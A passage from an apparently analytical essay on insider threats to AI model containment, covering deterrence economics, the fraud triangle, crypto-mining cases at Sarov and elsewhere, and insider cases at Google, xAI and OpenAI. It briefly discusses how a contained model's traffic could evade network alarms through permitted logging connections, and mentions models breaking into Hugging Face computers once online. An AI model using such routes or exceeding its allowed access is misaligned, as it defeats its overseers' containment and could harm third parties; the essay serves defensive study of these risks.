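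The notes solve the problem backwards from the last period of employment. In that period, an official who takes a bribe risks losing the difference between her wage and what she could earn elsewhere. To deter her, this premium has to be at least the bribe multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that she is caught. This is the insider's formula from the employer's side. To protect against a $1 million bribe, the employer needs a premium of $9 million if it catches 10% of offenders, $1 million if it catches half, and about $110,000 if it catches 90%.

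Deterring an official costs less in earlier periods, because if the employer catches her then, she also loses the premium still to come. The same money can therefore deter her throughout her career if she receives it at the end. A pension works this way if the employer can cancel it for misconduct, and so does a bond, which the employee deposits at the start and gets back if she leaves with a clean record.

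*Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the same theory to American police. It also describes state and municipal pension systems as badly underfunded. This presumably weakens the deterrent, since an officer who doubts that her pension will be paid has less to lose. Shares in an AI company likewise deter a researcher less if she expects their price to fall.

Unvested shares resemble Becker and Stigler's pension, but the amount at risk falls after each vesting date unless the company keeps granting new shares. With a pension paid at the end, an employee has more to lose as the date approaches. Without new share grants, the deterrent is weakest for a long-serving employee who is thinking of leaving, and she may also have the widest access. An unvested grant can also give an employee a reason to stay without deterring her from misconduct. Prosecutors allege,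 though it remains unproven, that the accused OpenAI engineer told a Saudi contact he wouldn't leave until his stock vested.

In Becker's model, a company could replace almost all of its monitoring with a very large forfeit. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few extremely hard. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* observes that governments can't go that far, because fairness and constitutional law require the punishment to fit the crime. The limit for a company is more practical, because an employee can't forfeit more than she has. A company that can cancel a $2.2 million grant on an accusation of misconduct would also have a financial incentive to accuse employees.

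### Being caught, or being punished?

Judges and criminologists have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this is true only if offenders enjoy risk. If they are indifferent to risk, a 10% rise in the chance of conviction deters them as much as a 10% rise in the penalty, and if they dislike risk, the rise in the penalty deters them more.

This conclusion depends on the offender keeping the proceeds even if she is caught. If she would lose them, raising p deters her more than raising L by the same proportion, even when she is indifferent to risk, because a higher p also makes her less likely to keep the gain. With a 10% chance of detection and L at $3.36 million, doubling the loss raises the break-even gain from $0.37 million to $0.75 million, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to $0.84 million. The gap grows as detection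 becomes more likely. Doubling the chance of detection from 45% to 90% raises the break-even gain from $2.7 million to $30.2 million, while doubling the loss at 45% raises it only to $5.5 million.

Most of the evidence suggests that the likelihood of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker cites two early studies of seven serious crimes across American states, in which conviction rates usually had the larger effect. Nagin reviews later research in *Deterrence* and refines the claim, concluding that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. Durlauf and Nagin find little evidence that harsher punishment deters strongly, but very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. The National Institute of Justice, the US government's research agency for criminal justice, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" in *Five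 Things About Deterrence* (2016), but it took this from another essay by Nagin. The last three findings are not independent, because they all draw on Nagin's work, and they concern the crimes that police deal with.

Research on business crime is closer to this setting but less encouraging. *What works?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 58 studies, examined laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the strategies studied on their own, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department rating, classes such strategies as ineffective overall. But it defines corporate crime as conduct by a company or by an employee acting on its behalf. An insider who connects a model for money acts against her employer, which therefore has a strong reason to look for her.

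A potential offender also has to act on her own estimate of p, and people estimate it badly. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a book chapter, reports that the average citizen knows reasonably well which punishments the law allows, but not how likely or how large they are in practice. Van Rooij writes in *How to Punish a Corporation* that corporate offenders are no better informed. If an AI company secretly records every change to its network settings, it may catch more people, but the records won't deter anyone who doesn't know about them. Van Rooij warns that publicity can also backfire if it teaches people that punishment is rare.

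The penalty still matters. If a company catches half of its offenders and only takes back what they made, L is zero and every scheme with a positive gain is worth trying.

### Debt, grievance and excuses

In interviews with criminologists, people convicted of stealing from their employers talked less about the odds than about how they had seen themselves. *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (Cressey, 1952) draws on long interviews with about 125 prisoners in Illinois, California and Indiana who had taken jobs of financial trust in good faith and then abused that trust.

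The prisoners had not needed any criminal training. They stole, or hid the theft, with skills they used every day at work, and all but one said that anybody in the same job could have done it as easily. One accountant pointed out that learning to detect embezzlement on his course had amounted to learning how to do it. Engineers who maintain a model's network boundary could similarly use their everyday skills to get around it. Many of the prisoners also said they had succeeded because they were on good terms with the people who should have checked their work.

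Cressey found that the embezzlers he studied needed an excuse before they could steal. They told themselves that they were "borrowing", and some who believed they could repay the money never came to think of themselves as criminals.

Later writers turned Cressey's work into the *fraud triangle*, a name that he never used himself, according to *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*. Lokanan (2015), in *Challenges to the fraud triangle*, sets out the three elements, all of which the theory requires:

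- Pressure, which for Cressey meant a financial problem that the person feels unable to share. Later studies add gambling, drugs, an expensive way of life, and resentment over pay or promotion.
- Opportunity, which usually means weak controls and someone who knows how to get round them.
- Rationalisation, the story that makes the act acceptable to the person committing it.

A high salary doesn't remove the pressure. An engineer with $2.2 million in unvested shares can't use them to pay a gambling debt due on Friday. She may also compare herself with colleagues who joined a year earlier and became far richer. In Becker's terms, both would make a dollar today worth more to her than is assumed in the table. AlWehaib mentions that embezzlers excuse themselves by saying that the money is a loan or that it makes up for unfair treatment at work. Someone connecting a model might tell herself that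 she is only running a test and will close the route by Monday, or that the company wastes far more computing than she will use. These are guesses, since nobody has interviewed such a person.

Moore and Pope (2026), in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises*, cite a review by Homer in which 27 of 33 studies supported all three elements of the fraud triangle and 32 supported at least one, though supporting only one is an easy test to pass. They also report the main criticisms, which are that Cressey interviewed only convicted people and that the triangle explains past frauds better than it predicts new ones.

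The evidence is stronger for some elements than for others. In *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, Klenowski and Copes (2013) repeated Cressey's study with 25 men in federal prison for crimes at work. About half mentioned no problem they had been unable to share, but the evidence for excuses was strong. *The Fraud Triangle revisited*, based on 13 company fraudsters in Austria and Switzerland, concludes that opportunity is necessary but not sufficient for fraud. Both samples are small and consist of people who had been investigated, and prisoners may have made up the excuses they remember after the crime.

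The *critical path* model puts more weight on the person's history and on what the employer does. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes it in detail, drawing on cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence. The path has four elements, roughly in the order they occur: personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder or earlier rule-breaking; stress at home, at work or over money; behaviour that worries colleagues; and an employer who ignores the warning signs or handles them badly. Risk grows as these accumulate, but few people with some of them ever do harm, and good management can stop a person from getting that far.

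Shaw and Sellers name Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, as one of four spies whose initial motives included financial stress. Trouble at work appears more often than money. They cite an unpublished analysis by Rhiannon Weaver in which 78% of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work, such as a poor review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had before they handed over secrets.

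These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many innocent employees had a poor review or a stressful year. It could easily be most of them. Shaw and Sellers admit that the field is "in its infancy" and hasn't established that it can predict who will act.

They also disagree with Becker about motive. He thinks offenders can have the same motives as anybody else and differ only in what they stand to lose. They write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". If they are right, most researchers would refuse even when the expected gain outweighed the risk, and a company should worry about a few troubled employees. If Becker is right, a large enough gain would tempt people who had shown no warning signs. Cressey's prisoners, who committed crimes without thinking of themselves as criminals, fit Becker's view rather better. The cases behind the critical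 path can't show who is right, because a calm employee who sold something once and stopped would probably never appear among them.

Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage in a study of critical infrastructure. They read this as a warning that dismissal can make an angry person more dangerous. The economic explanation is that someone who has lost her job and her unvested shares has much less left to lose, so L is smallest just before and after she leaves. Both accounts give a company good reason to end her access before telling her she is dismissed.

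### Why head-count matters

A pay package may deter the typical engineer by a wide margin and still not protect the company, because a single exception is enough. If each person with suitable access has a chance q of giving in during a year, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 0.1%, so that 999 out of 1,000 people do not give in during a year. The chance of at least one case in that year is about 5% among 50 people and 39% among 500. Over five years, if the risk stays the same, these figures rise to 22% and 92%.

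The 0.1% is invented, because no one has measured how often AI researchers give in to this kind of temptation. It could be ten times too high, in which case the yearly figure for 500 people would be about 5%. A researcher who gave in might also fail, because she lacked the right permissions or got caught.

Employees don't decide independently. Five hundred of them may share a vesting date, a fall in the share price or a grievance against the same executive. If that shared risk leaves the average q unchanged, a year with no cases is more likely than the formula gives, but so is a year in which several people give in together. That would be particularly bad where the company relies on one employee to check another.

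The person who gives in is also unlikely to be typical. Out of 500 people, she will tend to be the one with the most pressing debts or the strongest grievance. She may also be the one who overestimates what the model can earn or believes that nobody reads the logs. We can therefore learn little about her from an average salary or an average estimate of p.

A company can try to lower each person's yearly risk, q, through pay, vetting or limits on staff trading, or it can lower the number of people with access, n. A reduction in n is much easier to verify. If 500 people have access, keeping the yearly chance of a case below 1% requires a q of about one in 50,000, and no company has enough staff to find out whether it has achieved that. If ten people have access, q can be about one in 1,000.

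## Has anyone connected other isolated computers for profit?

Insiders have repeatedly used their employers' computers to mine cryptocurrency. In two cases, both at nuclear sites, investigators or the press reported that insiders had connected an isolated system to the internet to do it. Mining means doing the calculations that keep a cryptocurrency's shared record of payments up to date, in return for new coins. The better-documented case, at Russia's nuclear weapons centre in the closed city of Sarov, is the closest known precedent for connecting a contained model.

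### The engineers at Sarov

The Sarov centre made the first Soviet nuclear weapon in 1949, and outsiders need the government's permission to enter the city. In 2011 the centre switched on a supercomputer capable of one petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations a second. It was then the twelfth most powerful in the world, according to The Hacker News (2018). The centre kept its supercomputers on a network with no link to the internet.

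In February 2018 the centre announced "an attempt" to use its equipment for personal needs, including mining. It did not say when this happened or how many people were involved, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab* (2018). CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news outlet, cites local media reports that the men's job was to look after the site and its technology. That is a weak source, but if it is right, the men already had much of the access they needed, like the engineers who maintain a model's network boundary.

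Early reports overstated the charges. Meduza's *The dangers of mining cryptocurrency at work* (2018) reports that Mash, a tabloid-linked Telegram channel, claimed two engineers faced up to 20 years for treason. Igor Pastukhov, a lawyer not involved in the case, told the newspaper Kommersant that Russian law had no penalty for mining itself. According to YUST's *Bitcoin minings the Nuclear physics* (2018), a summary by his law firm, he thought prosecutors might use a law against causing damage by abusing trust, which carried up to five years, or a new law protecting critical computer systems, which carried up to six.

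The Sarov city court convicted three men in autumn 2019, and none of them of treason:

- Denis Baykov received a fine of 450,000 roubles (about $7,000) for illegally accessing computer information and breaking the rules for operating computers.
- Andrei Shatokhin received a suspended sentence of four years and a fine.
- Andrei Rybkin received three years and three months in a penal colony and a fine of 200,000 roubles. The court convicted him of the same two offences as Baykov, and also of spreading a computer virus.

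The prison terms come from The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The fines for Rybkin and Shatokhin come from Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019), which rounds Rybkin's term down to three years.

### Did the connection raise the alarm?

Most press reports say the engineers were caught because they connected the supercomputer to the internet. RFE/RL's *Russian Nuclear Supercomputer 'Caught Mining Bitcoin'* traces this account to the centre's press service, which told Mash that an employee's attempt to connect the machine had alerted security staff. Morris (2018), in *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin*, also wrote that going online set off a warning in the security department.

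The reports differ in detail. The Russian news agency Regnum, in *На суперкомпьютере в ядерном центре в Сарове пытались майнить криптовалюту* (2018), cited the website SecurityLab for the claim that an automatic system had informed the FSB, Russia's security service, directly. The Hacker News reported that the men were caught while trying to connect, but Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reported that they had already succeeded.

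Alexei Kovalyov, a defence lawyer in the case, gave a different account to the state-funded broadcaster RT in 2019. He said the men had written special software to avoid detection and had mined some bitcoins before anyone caught them. "They were not detained on the first day they began to mine," he said. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) credits the quotation to RT, while CoinGeek repeats it without giving a source.

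The court materials support Kovalyov on how long the mining lasted. According to the materials, which The Moscow Times cites from the news agency Interfax, the men mined from May to September 2017, mostly at night and on unused computers. Kovalyov also had little obvious reason to exaggerate how long his side had got away with it, whereas the centre had good reason to describe a failed attempt. The mining ended about five months before the first press reports in February 2018, so security staff may have discovered it before the public heard about it.

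However, the same court materials make it less certain that anyone put the supercomputer online. In September 2019, the court's press service said that Baykov had tried to mine on one of the supercomputers. In October, it said that the three men had used idle work computers through the institute's local network. Meduza's summary of the October statement mentions neither a supercomputer nor an internet connection. The men may have used both kinds of machine.

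Mining can't earn anything without some contact with the outside world. A miner needs fresh data about recent payments, which for bitcoin changes roughly every ten minutes, and has to send its results back. If the men really earned coins for months, some route out must have stayed open, or somebody must have carried the data across. They may have mined quietly on office computers through an unmonitored link, then set off the alarm when they tried to connect the supercomputer. That would reconcile the accounts, but it is a guess, and no published source confirms it.

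In the alarm version, a closed network with a good alarm stopped trusted experts almost at once, while by Kovalyov's account they got around the same defences for up to five months. His version is more credible about how long it lasted, but the evidence for a live connection from the supercomputer itself comes mainly from the alarm version. Sarov is therefore a good example of insiders misusing a closed site's computers for money, but it is less certain that they connected an isolated machine.

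The reports give no figure for the men's earnings, but they put the damage to the centre at $17,700 (a little over a million roubles), or about $5,900 for each man. The machine was also poorly suited to mining bitcoin, because by 2017 serious miners used purpose-built chips that were far more efficient than general-purpose computers. By the break-even formula, a gain of this size is worth the risk of prison only to someone who thinks detection is very unlikely. The concealment software may have convinced the men of this, or they may not have weighed the gain against the risk at all.

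### Mining at other institutions

According to Nextgov, the Sarov centre's spokeswoman, Tatyana Zalesskaya, told Interfax that similar attempts had recently come to light at several large companies with a lot of computing power. The centre did not name the companies.

In the second nuclear case, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, searched the South Ukraine nuclear power plant in July 2019 and found mining equipment, including six graphics cards, in its administrative offices. It also seized equipment from the National Guard unit that protects the plant. Investigators suspected staff of connecting part of the plant's internal network to the internet, and treated this as a possible leak of state secrets about the plant's physical protection. The equipment was not on the network that runs the reactors. Six graphics cards can't have earned much, and the possible exposure of secrets was a far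 bigger danger to the plant than the theft of electricity.

The sums involved are better documented for mining on publicly funded research computers. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of computing time on supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. The researcher worked remotely and reached one of the machines through a mirror site in Europe, possibly to hide the activity. The universities cut off the researcher's access.

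In Australia, an IT contractor at the national science agency, CSIRO, used its supercomputers to mine about A$9,400 worth of cryptocurrency. The mining cost the agency about A$76,000. In 2020, a court gave him a 15-month sentence, which he could serve in the community.

So the American researcher cost the owners at least 15 times what the mining brought in, and the Australian contractor about eight times. A business that paid for its own computing would lose money at those rates, but an insider doesn't pay for it, so almost any income is profit. The same would be true of someone using a contained model, for example to search for flaws in smart contracts. A company therefore can't rule out a scheme just because it would be unprofitable for a business.

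These research computers already had outside connections, and both miners had some legitimate access. Their offence is closer to using an approved AI model for personal gain than to connecting a contained one to the internet.

An insider may want only a site's electricity. *Экс-замглавы СИЗО "Бутырка" получил почти три года работ из-за криптовалюты*, an April 2026 report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, covers the sentencing of Andrei Tsyganov, a former deputy head of Moscow's Butyrka remand prison. He and a senior engineer, Maxim Kolchkov, had set up a bitcoin farm in a technical room on the fifth floor of the prison's psychiatric hospital. The prison service's internal security staff found it. Tsyganov got two years and ten months of forced labour and Kolchkov one year and eleven months, although the prosecutor had asked for prison. The case involved no isolated computer, but it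 did involve a manager with authority over the building working with an engineer who understood its equipment.

### What carries over to AI companies

Three employees mined cryptocurrency at Sarov even though it had many of the protections that people propose for AI laboratories, including a guarded site in a closed city, a separate network and a security service that treated violations as crimes. They had the skill to hide what they were doing and access to one or more valuable machines that sat idle at night. They also worked together, whereas an honest colleague would have noticed one person acting alone. The same conditions could arise at an AI company.

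The potential gains are harder to compare. Mined coins sell within minutes at a public price, and a miner can estimate her income before she starts. An employee with a contained model has to find something profitable for it to do, which the trading trials suggest is hard, so fewer people would probably try. However, the amount of computing limits mining income but not the value of a software flaw the model might find. The small sums in the mining cases therefore don't show that an AI insider's gains would be small.

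Mining is also unusually easy to notice. It keeps processors at full load for as long as it runs, so anyone who checks a machine that should be idle at night can detect the extra heat and electricity use. An AI agent working around the clock would leave a similar trace, though it might be hard to pick out on a cluster that researchers already keep busy. A few dozen extra questions to a model would barely change the load.

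An alarm like the one reported at Sarov would be harder to build at an AI company. On a network that should have no internet connection, the alarm can go off at any connection. OpenAI's training environment still allowed some outbound traffic after the July 2026 break-in, for services such as logging. An insider who sent a model's traffic through one of those services would be using a permitted connection, so security staff would have to notice something wrong with the traffic's contents or destination.

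The biggest difference is that an AI model, once online, might find and break into other computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Connecting a supercomputer to mine bitcoin may expose secrets or let an attacker in, but the mining program itself only does calculations. In the mining cases, the owners paid for the electricity and computing, whereas a connected model could harm strangers, whose losses might be unrelated to what the insider earned.

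We know about all of these cases because somebody caught the miners, so we can't use them to estimate what share of insiders get caught. There could have been ten attempts or a thousand behind the same handful of convictions. Employers may also prefer to dismiss a miner quietly, especially when the sums are small. Miners are probably easier to catch than someone who needs a contained model for one afternoon, because a miner has to keep a heavy load running for weeks or months to earn anything.

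## What have insiders at AI companies done for money?

Insiders at AI companies have copied confidential files and used their employer's secrets to place bets, and prosecutors accuse one of bugging a meeting room. No one has alleged that any insider in the cases below connected a contained model to the internet, but the cases give some idea of what tempts well-paid technical staff, how long such people go unnoticed, and what happens to them afterwards.

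### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's own AI chips, a networking card, and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one machine. A jury found he had stolen more than 2,000 pages, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

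Around June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By December he was joining investor meetings, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document in which the company claims experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

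Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look like he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had held them outside Google's control for more than a year and a half.

At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating violations of Google's staff rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

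Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he made the uploads, knew or intended that they would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after the last upload.

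On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months. Chhabria went above that range because he thought it understated what Ding had done.

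Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government has sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

If the engineer in the break-even example, who had $2.2 million in shares, received a sentence like this, most of what she could lose would still be her job and her shares. The example already included three years of lost pay. Ding's punishment would add about $214,000, plus legal fees and whatever she would pay to stay out of prison for a year.

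### Xuechen Li and xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking trade secrets, and then sued OpenAI, which had been recruiting him (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). The suit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, claimed that former xAI employees had taken confidential information when they left for OpenAI, including source code related to xAI's chatbot, Grok.

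Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of that suit in February 2026 and permanently dismissed the next on 15 June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

Her ruling clears OpenAI of xAI's claims, but whether Li took anything from xAI is a matter for the separate suit against him. His case is therefore evidence of what an AI company fears when an engineer leaves for a rival, not of what an insider did.

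### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The break-even example uses the pay of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. He joined in July 2025 and worked on the company's product team, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried.

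OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. It had been there for about two days before they found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog summary of the Justice Department's announcement, cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. On 5 October he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. The same day he left a bag in a different room, and security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder like the first. The FBI arrested him four days later, and OpenAI fired him.

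He allegedly used AI tools in two ways. CBS News reports that he used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to build the recorder and encrypt its memory card. At work, he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI firm. When ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he tried to find out what staff had written about the meeting, for example on Slack. Asking Codex was more discreet than asking colleagues, who might have wondered why a product engineer wanted to know, but it left a record that prosecutors could quote.

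Investigators found 540 recordings on a device belonging to a former OpenAI engineer, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors say he sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and uploaded at least some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. His phone also held a photograph of what looks like a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

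Prosecutors have not settled on a motive. They say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly invited Alfozan to join a new AI venture in the kingdom, and that he agreed but wanted his shares to vest first. He was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects", to help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

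The case that Alfozan was a spy has since weakened. In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. About a week later, a prosecutor said in court that Alfozan did have trade-secret material on his computer, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Prosecutors may distinguish between having such material and stealing it, but the reports don't make this clear. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations. The maximum sentence is five years.

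Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. One of his lawyers, David Rizk, argues that Alfozan has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. Antena 3 reports that the defence portrays him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intent. After refusing bail in October, Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

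The charge does not involve a model. After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Even if every allegation is true, he mainly exploited his presence in the building.

### Bets on company secrets

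In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, including Polymarket. An internal investigation identified the person, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which cites WIRED. OpenAI bans such trading, but it has not named the employee or described the bets, so outsiders can't tell how much money was involved.

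There may have been other such bets. Polymarket's users are pseudonymous, but anyone can see what each account, or *wallet*, has traded. The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, all on events at OpenAI. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet heavily on his return and made more than $16,000. Later, bets from 13 new wallets totaled over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched a web browser.

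Nobody has publicly linked these wallets to the dismissed employee or shown that their owners worked at OpenAI. A well-informed outsider could have guessed that Altman would return. The browser bets are more suspicious because so many new wallets appeared at once, though the $309,000 refers to their stakes, not their winnings.

A gain of $16,000 is tiny compared with an engineer's pay and, like the $15,000 bribe, would be worth the risk only if detection were very unlikely. An employee who does it anyway may think a pseudonymous wallet is almost impossible to trace. Or she may not think of it as something that could get her fired, much as Cressey's embezzlers told themselves they were borrowing.

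This case is the closest of the four to connecting a model to the internet for money, because the employee apparently wanted cash rather than a career elsewhere. It also shows why many employees would have little reason to use a model. Someone who knows next week's launch date can bet on a near-certainty, while a contained model could only give them forecasts, which might well lose money, judging by the trading trials.

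### Contractors and suppliers

Ding, Li, Alfozan and the dismissed bettor all worked directly for an AI company, but outside firms have access that matters at least as much for containment. The testing firm Irregular, for example, gave models internet access by mistake. An employee of such a firm could do the same on purpose and claim it was a mistake.

A contractor may also have less to lose. Suppose one earns $150,000 a year, owns no shares in the AI company and would lose three years' pay if caught. At a 50% chance of detection, a gain of $450,000 would make the risk worthwhile, compared with $3.36 million for the engineer with unvested shares. Some testers surely earn far more than this assumed salary. The contractor's employer also has a strong reason to watch its staff, since it could lose the client over one such incident. Still, the man who mined cryptocurrency on the Australian science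 agency's supercomputers was an IT contractor, which is perhaps relevant.

Trade-secret prosecutions also suggest that a scheme can involve more than one company. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors accuse three engineers of conspiring to steal from Google and other technology firms and of moving confidential data to places including Iran. The charges concern data, not access to a model. But if they are true, checking only one company's staff would have revealed only part of the scheme.

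### What were they after?

The table separates the motives that prosecutors, companies or courts have discussed in each case.

| Insider | Money | A better job or own company | A foreign state | Grievance | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Indirectly, through his company | Yes: talks about a senior post, then his own start-up | The jury thought so; the judge found too little evidence | None alleged | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; appealing |
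| Li, xAI | Not central to the suit against OpenAI | xAI alleged that he took secrets while moving to a rival | None alleged | None alleged | Suit against OpenAI dismissed; it did not decide the claims against Li |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Possible, according to prosecutors | Possible: an invitation to join a Saudi venture | Prosecutors raised it, then said they knew of no evidence | None alleged | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial on bail |
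| Unnamed employee, OpenAI | Yes, through bets | None alleged | None alleged | None alleged | Dismissed |

Grievance is missing from all four cases. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an AI safety organisation. This may be the nearest thing to grievance at an AI company, but giving information to such an organisation is not an obvious way to make money. Four cases are far too few to conclude that grievance matters less at AI companies than in the espionage cases behind the critical-path model.

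A better job is the most common motive in the table, and it changes the break-even calculation by adding to what the insider can gain and reducing what she can lose. An engineer with an equally well-paid job waiting elsewhere no longer risks three years without pay, so her potential loss falls from $3.36 million to the $2.2 million in shares. Once the shares vest, she has little to fear except prosecution, and she may not fear that if the new job is in a country that won't extradite her. Prosecutors made a similar argument when they opposed bail for Alfozan, noting that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

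But people who want a better job have little reason to connect a contained model. A new employer wants designs, code or weights it can keep, and the old employer can cut off a live connection at any moment. Ding copied documents over many months and could still use them after he left. If his motive is typical, AI companies should expect more theft than unauthorised connections. Someone who connects a model for money would have to want income while still working at the company, and of these insiders only the bettor clearly did.

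### What can the absence of a public case show?

The cases of Ding, Li and Alfozan became public through court filings, and journalists reported the bettor's dismissal. If a company found an improper connection, closed it and quietly dismissed the engineer, there might be no court case or news story, and the company would usually have no duty to tell the public. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

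How much the lack of public cases tells us depends on how often a case would come out. If n insiders have connected a contained model for money, and each case independently has a chance d of becoming public, the chance that we would have heard of none is

(1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose that companies catch half of these insiders and that one in five of those cases becomes public. Each case then has a 10% chance of becoming public. If there had been five cases, the chance of hearing about none would be 59%, and it would take 29 cases to bring that chance below 5%. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, five cases would leave only a 3% chance of hearing about none. So the absence of public cases is fairly good evidence that this isn't happening all the time, but it can't distinguish between no cases and a handful unless most cases become public.

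Nobody knows d, the share of cases that become public, but there are reasons to think it is lower for connecting a model to the internet than for theft. After a theft, the company may need a court to recover the files or to stop a rival from using them. After an improper connection, the company can close the route itself, and a public trial would reveal the weakness to others. Some deliberate connections may also have been publicly reported as mistakes.

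A case would be much more likely to become public if the connected model did serious damage outside the company. A company whose systems it broke into could disclose the break-in on its own, and police would have a reason to ask who had connected the model. The cases most likely to stay hidden are therefore small ones, such as a few weeks of unsuccessful trading.

Cases have also had little time to appear. Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after his first upload. OpenAI's offline training began only on 1 October 2026. If an insider connected a model to the internet that day and the case took as long as Ding's to reach an indictment, the public would not hear about it until the summer of 2028.

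## Which access controls stop one person from connecting a model?

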